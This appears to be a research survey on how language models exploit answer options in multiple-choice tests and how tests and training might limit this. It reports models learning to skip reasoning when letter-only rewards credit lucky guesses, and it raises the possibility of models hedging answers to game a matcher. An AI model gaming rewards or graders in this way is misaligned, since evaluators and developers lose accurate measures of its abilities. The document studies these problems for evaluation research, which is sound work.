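Hint studies can check whether the model switches its answer to the suggested option, but an option list doesn't suggest one answer. It may help the model reject several options. If it helps the model find the correct answer, the result looks the same as if the model had derived that answer correctly.

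A test for option use therefore needs a different *ground truth*, the independent record against which researchers check a reader's judgements. This record should show whether the model would have succeeded without seeing the options while it reasoned, rather than whether the trace mentions them.

Detectors built specifically for option use are hard to find, even among work from 2026. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a score for hidden reasoning in general. The score compares a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt with its behaviour when told to reason step by step and when told not to. A high score means the model behaves as though it were reasoning, even if no steps are visible. Without adjustment, the score was also high for one-step arithmetic and for looking up numerical facts. A model that silently tested every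 option could score as high as one that solved the problem from the stem.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested models on 900 theory-of-mind questions about stories, both in free response and with seven options, one of which was "I don't know". Adding the options raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 33% to 45% and Qwen3-32B's from 25% to 37%. On questions the researchers had certified as resistant to shortcuts, accuracy rose from 10% to 24–29%.

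The researchers then hid parts of the stories to see what the answers depended on. For 74–75% of correct multiple-choice answers, the most influential paragraph was the one that should decide the answer. Its influence was weaker on questions with more levels of belief. At the fifth level, hiding it lowered Qwen3's log-probability by only about one nat, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The researchers consider this consistent with answering by elimination.

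Blind guessing could produce much of the same pattern. A model that knew 33% of the answers and guessed among the six options other than "I don't know" would score 44%. If it knew 25%, it would score about 38%, and if it knew 10%, 25%. These figures are close to the actual scores. A lucky guess also depends little on the deciding paragraph. The method tests how the model responds to changes in the story, so it doesn't show whether someone could detect option use by reading a trace.

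### A paired test for trace readers

Researchers could test trace readers by running the same model on the same questions with the options shown and hidden. The questions would need to make sense without options and have one clear answer. The model might answer each question 20 times in each condition, with the options in a different order each time they are shown.

In the options-hidden runs, the model would reason from the stem and then choose a letter without further reasoning. It could still guess, as it can when the options are shown, so the comparison wouldn't need a correction for guessing. If researchers couldn't turn off the model's reasoning for that last step, they would have to use free response and correct for guessing.

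If a model answers a question correctly much more often with the options shown than with them hidden, its success on that question probably depends on seeing the options while it reasons. Researchers could label a question *option-dependent* if the difference in accuracy is at least 50 percentage points.

Random variation would produce some false labels. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly whether or not it sees the options. With 10 runs per condition, it has a 2.1% chance of scoring at least 50 percentage points higher with the options shown. With 20 runs per condition, the chance falls to 0.1%.

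Arcuschin and colleagues encountered this problem with their yes-or-no pairs. They used 10 responses per question and required a 50-point difference in accuracy. When they collected far more responses for eight models with low rates of inconsistency, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified. Researchers using the paired test should likewise confirm each label with new runs.

A label applies to a question, not to every successful run on it. If s is 90% and h is 20%, the model would probably have answered correctly in some of the options-shown runs anyway. The estimated share of successes that depended on the options is

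(s − h) / s = (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.90

or about 78%, assuming that the options never spoiled an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Even a perfect reader could therefore disagree with the label on roughly a fifth of the successful traces for this question.

The researchers would next give a person or a model one trace for each question, taken from a successful run with the options shown, and ask whether the success depended on the options. This reader would not know the results of the other runs. A second reader should make the same judgment from the questions and options alone, because someone might guess without reading a trace that success on an equation with four numerical options depends on those options. The first reader's advantage over the second would show how much the traces contribute.

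The labels would miss some uses of the options. A strong model would solve x³ + x = 68 with or without the options, so the question would not count as option-dependent. But when the options are shown, the model might solve it by substituting them into the equation. A reader who noticed this would be right that the model used the options, but would be wrong to conclude that it needed them. Researchers should ask readers about use and need separately, because the paired runs can check only judgements about need.

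A model that succeeds only when it sees the options isn't necessarily taking a shortcut either. In the bedding question, GPT-4o may have used the options only as a reminder to count the buyers. People would still have to distinguish such cases from substitution and elimination.

### How much a flag is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly with the options shown, and 200 of these correct answers are option-dependent. A reader flags 80% of the 200 (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800.

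| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-dependent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not option-dependent | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 traces the reader flags, 160 are option-dependent, so its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 67%. The reader judges a larger share of all the traces correctly, 88%.

Precision depends heavily on how common option dependence is. If only 50 of the 1,000 successes were option-dependent, the same reader would flag 40 of them and 95 of the others, and its precision would fall to 30%. Reducing false alarms raises precision most. With 200 option-dependent successes and a false-alarm rate of 2%, precision would be 160/176, or 91%.

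A reader that is unreliable on single traces can still help to estimate how common option dependence is. The reader in the table flags 24% of the traces. If researchers know its recall and false-alarm rate from the paired test, they can correct the total:

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

This gives the true share, 20%. But the correction works only if the error rates are the same for the traces under study. Suppose a newer model has the same 200 option-dependent successes but leaves more of its reasoning unwritten, so the reader catches only 40% of them. The reader would flag 80 option-dependent traces and 80 others, or 16% of the total, and the old correction would give an estimate of about 9%. Researchers would wrongly conclude that the newer model depended less on the options.

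## How can tests and training limit option shortcuts?

Readers can't reliably catch option shortcuts in a model's trace, so researchers also look for ways to prevent them. Test designers can delay, omit or rewrite the options. Developers can change the training that may teach models to use shortcuts.

### Hiding the options until the reasoning is done

The two-stage format, which researchers have used to measure option use, can also serve as the test itself. The model reasons with the options hidden, then sees them and must choose a letter immediately. It can't substitute the options into an equation or adjust its method to fit them, and a program can still grade the letter. Raman and colleagues recommend this format and reporting separate scores for reasoning and selection.

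Delaying the options works only if the model stops reasoning when they appear. A reasoning model that starts again can test or eliminate options as freely as in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Raman and colleagues tested reasoning models this way and counted a question as correct if the model answered it correctly in either the two-stage test or free response. The models scored higher by this measure than when they saw the options from the start. Having two chances raised their scores, but the result gives no sign that the delay removed the advantage of seeing the options.

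Adding the "none correct" placeholder to the second list makes elimination riskier, because the right answer is sometimes missing, but it doesn't stop a model from substituting each option into an equation. A more direct solution is to turn off the model's reasoning for the last step. Some open and commercial models allow this, but others, such as o1-preview, always reason before they answer.

*Think-to-Match*, a method from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, adds the answer options during the model's reasoning. The model starts with only the story and the question. A program watches for the word "wait", which reasoning models often write when they are about to reconsider. Just before the model writes it a third time or finishes thinking, the program inserts the options and a sentence saying it is time to choose by intuition. In the paper's example, the model then answers immediately.

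Think-to-Match raised scores on HiToM, the benchmark about objects that people move between containers. Part of the improvement may come from stopping the reasoning early. Early stopping alone, with the options visible throughout, raised the score of one 32-billion-parameter model from 0.571 to 0.701, but it made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B (0.680 to 0.682).

The method did not help on two other theory-of-mind benchmarks, ToMATO and ToMBench, because their questions often have many reasonable answers. In one ToMATO conversation, Liam tells his friend Ethan that he can see something is wrong, and the question is how Liam feels. In one option, he is frustrated and worried that Ethan is hiding something, and in another, he is anxious about raising a sensitive topic but eager to help. A model that has reasoned without the options might conclude that Liam is concerned, which fits both.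 It would then have to choose between them without having considered the difference.

Hiding the options therefore suits questions with one clear answer. For those questions, a tester may not need the options at all.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*. The model under test receives the question without the options and writes its own answer. A second model, the matcher, then receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, which can be the correct option from the original multiple-choice question. The matcher checks whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question.

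It is more common to ask a model to judge an answer without a reference, but this can be as hard as solving the problem because the model must determine whether the answer is correct. A matcher only has to recognise that "Vitamin B1" and "thiamine" are the same substance.

The researchers first tested answer matching on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They used rule-based software to get a true grade for every answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and compared each method against those grades.

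They measured agreement with *Scott's pi*, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each grader's own rate of marking answers correct, while pi uses the average of the two rates, p, so chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose the true grading marks 50 of 100 answers correct, multiple choice marks 75 correct, and the two agree on 65. The average rate is 0.625, so chance agreement is 0.625² + 0.375², or about 0.53. Pi is (0.65 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.25. Kappa would be 0.30, higher than pi because multiple choice marks many more answers correct than the true grading.

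The table shows the actual results.

| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Most probable option text, with no list shown | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Separate true-or-false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

A tiny matcher graded answers far better than a judge with 671 billion parameters. In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the true grade, the model had picked the right option after failing to produce the right answer on its own. Asking for a separate verdict on each option gave about the right overall accuracy, roughly 50% compared with 52% from answer matching, but it often credited the wrong questions, so its agreement with the true grades was low (pi = 0.43).

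Comparing 0.26 with 0.97 is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The judge and the matchers graded the same answers that the rule-based software graded, but in the first three rows the model answered again under a different prompt. It might have got different questions right even if the options gave it no help. Running the free-response test twice with different wording would show how much disagreement to expect from a change in wording alone.

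In most subjects, software can't supply the true grade, so the researchers graded answers from four leading models by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute on each answer. They kept only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that two annotators considered specific enough to answer without options and to have a single correct answer. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as another human did, and even a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

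The human graders also relied on the reference answers, since few people can check graduate-level questions in every subject. The study therefore shows that matchers compare answers well, but not that the reference answers are right. Faulty reference answers, like those in the atmospheric-science study, can mislead human graders and matchers equally.

Switching to answer matching changed how models ranked. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that rose, while a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Blind guessing can't explain these changes in rank, because it adds the most to the weakest models' scores but never enough to put them ahead of stronger ones. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, partly because models no longer gained points from lucky guesses. The best model the researchers tested reached 60%.

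Answer matching needn't cost more than multiple choice, although it uses a second model. Across 17 models, the total cost was no higher with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it was lower with the cheaper Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost comes from generating responses, which are shorter without options, and the matcher adds little. When models are given options, they typically solve the problem first, then try again or go through the options one by one if their result is not listed.

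### Where answer matching falls short

Many questions don't have a single correct answer. When Chandak and colleagues dropped the questions that were too vague or had several answers, they lost more than half, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. A test of law or ethics might lose most of its content. It would help to write several reference answers for each question, or to write new questions designed to be answered without options. Raman and colleagues similarly advise test designers to write stems that make sense without the options.

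Some tasks have too many correct answers to check by comparison with a single reference. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a correct answer may look nothing like the reference, but a program can easily check it for a loop. Translations, summaries, proofs and computer programs also have many good versions.

Matchers also make mistakes, and they can apply different standards, as the grading models in the video study did. Chandak and colleagues got more consistent results on their short factual answers, where three matchers ranked the models in nearly the same order. They found no sign that matchers favoured answers from their own model family.

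The researchers did not test what happens when a model's answers are tailored to the matcher. A model could give a vague answer, or list several so that one might be marked correct. Developers might unintentionally encourage this by training or selecting models on matched scores. Instructing the matcher to reject multiple answers would block the simplest version. The researchers also suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matched scores, because a model that excels only when another model grades it would then look suspicious.

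### Writing better options

Test designers who keep the options can try to make them less useful as shortcuts. Adding distractors reduces lucky guesses, but a solver can still test each option by substituting it into an equation, even with ten options instead of four. Raman and colleagues found that harder distractors did not reliably prevent models from exploiting the options.

The spacing of numerical options may matter more than how many there are. In the wallet question, any result between 0.29 and 0.77 led to the right letter because the neighbouring options were far away. Options of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46 would require a result between 0.43 and 0.45. They would also be harder to tell apart by roughly comparing profits, but a solver who checked each one precisely would still find the answer without calculus.

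Teachers have long had rules for writing good options. Balepur and colleagues based their BenchMarker toolkit partly on 19 such rules from nursing and other higher education. Under these rules, for example, writers should state the question clearly in the stem, make every distractor plausible and keep the grammar of the options consistent with the stem. A model checks each question against each rule, using a definition and six examples. BenchMarker also checks for shortcuts and searches the web for copies of each question.

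The team applied it to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of questions appeared to break two or more of the rules, which educators consider unacceptable. Questions from real student exams had far fewer problems than those written by crowdworkers or programs. However, the individual verdicts are only moderately reliable. On benchmark questions, agreement between the best single model and human annotators had a kappa of 0.53.

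Badly written questions affected the ranking of models more than shortcuts did. Removing every question with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The ranking didn't change when the questions with shortcuts were removed. But BenchMarker checks only for shortcuts that work without the stem, so it can't show whether substitution or elimination affects the ranking.

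### Repairs that create new faults

BenchMarker also shows how repairs can go wrong. MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder MMLU, and the ten models' average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. But the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the keyed answer is "zero", but a language model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Such a question lowers scores without testing anything more, because models split between two correct answers.

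GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag filtered to remove faulty questions. Filtering reduced the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues instead asked three models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, giving them a list of each question's faults. The share with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

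Even a careful fix to the options may only shift a cue from one option to another. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* describes a question that asks which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, following the rule that options should be of the same kind. Gemini then wrongly picked the glass bottle.

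That stopped Gemini from getting the right answer by luck, but it still relied on finding the odd one out, which was now a distractor instead of the key. This example covers only one question and one model, so it illustrates the method but can't show how well it works in general.

Ovcharov had the same problem on a larger scale with the Ukrainian judges' exam. With replacement distractors taken from real law, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low means the options still contain a cue, which now points away from the key. Replacements chosen to resemble the question made the key stand out, while those chosen to resemble the key reversed the cue. Ovcharov found no rule for choosing replacements that brought accuracy to 25%.

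Ovcharov's claim that the new set is as exploitable as the old one, because a solver could do the opposite, seems too strong. Someone who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would score (1 − 0.168)/3, or about 28%, compared with 38.6% before the change. A solver who understood the new cue might do better, but the repair was probably still an improvement.

A model may also find it easier to guess the answer when it wrote the distractors itself. When Sonnet wrote new distractors for 113 of the exam's questions, its choices-only accuracy on them was 38.1%, compared with 27.4% on the human-written versions. The sample was too small to establish a difference, but Ovcharov advises against using distractors from a model family that will take the test.

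### Filtering out questions that a model can guess

Deleting questions is easier than repairing them, but Ovcharov's filter, which relied on Claude Haiku 4.5, missed the questions that only stronger models could guess. GPT-5.6 could still answer about half of the remaining questions without the stem. The filter did remove questions that other models could guess too. On a sample of 200 deleted questions, 11 of 12 models scored between 52% and 79% without the stem.

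The filter also made the test reflect Haiku's preferences. It kept questions on which Haiku usually picked a distractor, so the remaining distractors are often ones Haiku tends to choose. Without the stem, 10 of the 12 other models chose the same option as Haiku on 42–53% of the remaining questions, compared with about 25% if their choices were unrelated. If those preferences also influence answers when the stem is visible, the filtered test will be unfairly hard for models that resemble Haiku.

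Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test. Filtering with Haiku alone removed about a third of the questions, and adding GPT-5.6 would remove many more. Ovcharov conjectures that stronger models may defeat the new filter too.

Removing questions that models can answer from the options alone can also delete good questions. The BenchMarker toolkit, which defines shortcuts more narrowly, would remove far fewer. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of the questions this way, but BenchMarker flagged only 6% as having shortcuts.

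Writers can avoid the problem by moving the content into the stem. In the Swiss law exams, for example, the stem contains numbered statements and the options only refer to their numbers. But a model that sees the stem can still judge the statements one at a time and eliminate combinations.

### Why training can reward shortcuts

None of these remedies change the model. A model may have learned during training to use the options, and developers might be able to prevent that.

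Reasoning models learn largely through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With multiple-choice questions, the program only has to check the letter, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward *spurious* if the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. Suppose a share f of attempts contain flawed reasoning. In a fraction λ of these, the model guesses blindly among n options. In the others, it picks the key with probability s, perhaps because the distractors are obviously wrong. The share of all attempts that earn a spurious reward is

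f × [(1 − λ)s + λ/n]

If f is 0.4, λ is 0.5, s is 0.6 and n is 4, the share is 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.125), or 17%. Raising the number of options to ten lowers the share only to 14%, because the extra options affect only the blind guesses. If the test keeps four options but replaces weak distractors with convincing ones, so that s falls to 0.2, the share drops to 9%.

Guo and colleagues found support for this in experiments with two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on MMLU-Pro questions cut down to the correct answer and one distractor, then tested the models with ten options. Qwen scored 39.9% after training with the distractors it was least likely to choose, and 47.0% after training with those it was most likely to choose. Llama scored 49.4% and 53.2%, respectively. With the weak distractors, both models soon got many of the training questions right on every attempt,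 and their responses became shorter. The researchers think the models were learning to skip the reasoning.

The problem may not be limited to multiple choice. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines shortcuts on difficult science benchmarks that grade only the final answer. It conjectures that rewarding only the final answer teaches models to guess an answer and then check it. Under such a reward, guessing is always better than giving up, and a derived answer earns the same reward as one found by searching. If so, removing the options would not be enough, and developers would have to reward or penalize the reasoning itself. The paper stresses that it has not shown training to be the cause, which would take an experiment that varies only the reward.

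### What developers do with multiple-choice training questions

Some developers avoid rewarding models for choosing the correct letter. According to Guo and colleagues, the makers of the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discard multiple-choice questions or turn them into open ones. The Nemotron-CrossThink project converts questions that make sense without options and drops those that don't, such as "Which of the following..." questions. Others keep the options in training. AlphaMed, a medical model, improved this way, but the model in a similar project, Med-RLVR, learned to skip the reasoning and give the answer straight away. These examples date from 2025, and the leading developers may do something different now.

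Guo and colleagues argue that discarding the options wastes the work of the experts who wrote the distractors, since a good distractor can expose a specific misunderstanding. They propose improving the distractors instead. A model writes a new distractor, and the researchers measure how often the model in training chooses it. If the model chooses it more often than the weakest existing distractor, it replaces that one. They repeat this seven times. They also check that no new distractor is correct, since in 222 of 5,000 questions at least one proposed distractor was another name for the right answer.

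The table compares this method with the alternatives. All the training used the same medical exam questions, and the scores are averages over five medical tests.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original multiple-choice questions | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed and unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
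| Questions rewritten in open form | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Improved distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Training with improved distractors gave the highest average scores, beating the next best method by 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama. But four of the five tests were multiple choice, which favours models trained with options. On the fifth, which asked for short answers, Llama scored slightly higher after training on rewritten questions (78.8%) than with improved distractors (77.6%), although Qwen still did best with improved distractors.

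Higher multiple-choice scores can't show that a model relies less on the options, because a model that had become better at comparing options would also score higher. The researchers found fewer spurious rewards with their method; in a sample of 200 pairs of responses, the rate fell from 26% to 11%. That suggests the training signal improved, but it doesn't show how the trained models solve new problems.

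Researchers could investigate this by giving each model in the table the same new questions with and without options and comparing the option gains. If the model trained on the original options had a larger gain than the one trained without them, rewarding letters would be a likely cause of option use. If the gains were equal, option use would probably have another cause, such as the guessing and checking that *Right Answer, Wrong Method* describes.

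### When the real task is a choice

None of these remedies makes sense if the model will be used to choose from a list. For example, a hospital may want software that assigns each patient to one of four levels of urgency. The levels are part of the task, and comparing a patient's symptoms with each one is the right way to do it. Hiding the levels until the end would test an ability the hospital doesn't need.

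A test's format should match how the model will be used. In the triage study, for example, a small Gemma model often gave suitable advice in its own words but then chose the neighbouring level of urgency. If patients will read the advice, the free-text score matters more. If the software has to enter a level in a hospital system, the multiple-choice score is the relevant one, because good advice doesn't make up for a wrong level.

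A test that asks a model to choose among several proposed repairs to a program should also let it work backward from the options. A good engineer would do this by running each repair and rejecting those that fail.

Such a test still has to resemble the real choice. Its distractors should be repairs that someone proposed and that failed, because a model may recognize invented distractors by their style. Some lists should contain no working repair, since a programmer has no guarantee that one of the proposals is right. A model that just picks the most plausible repair would fail on those lists.
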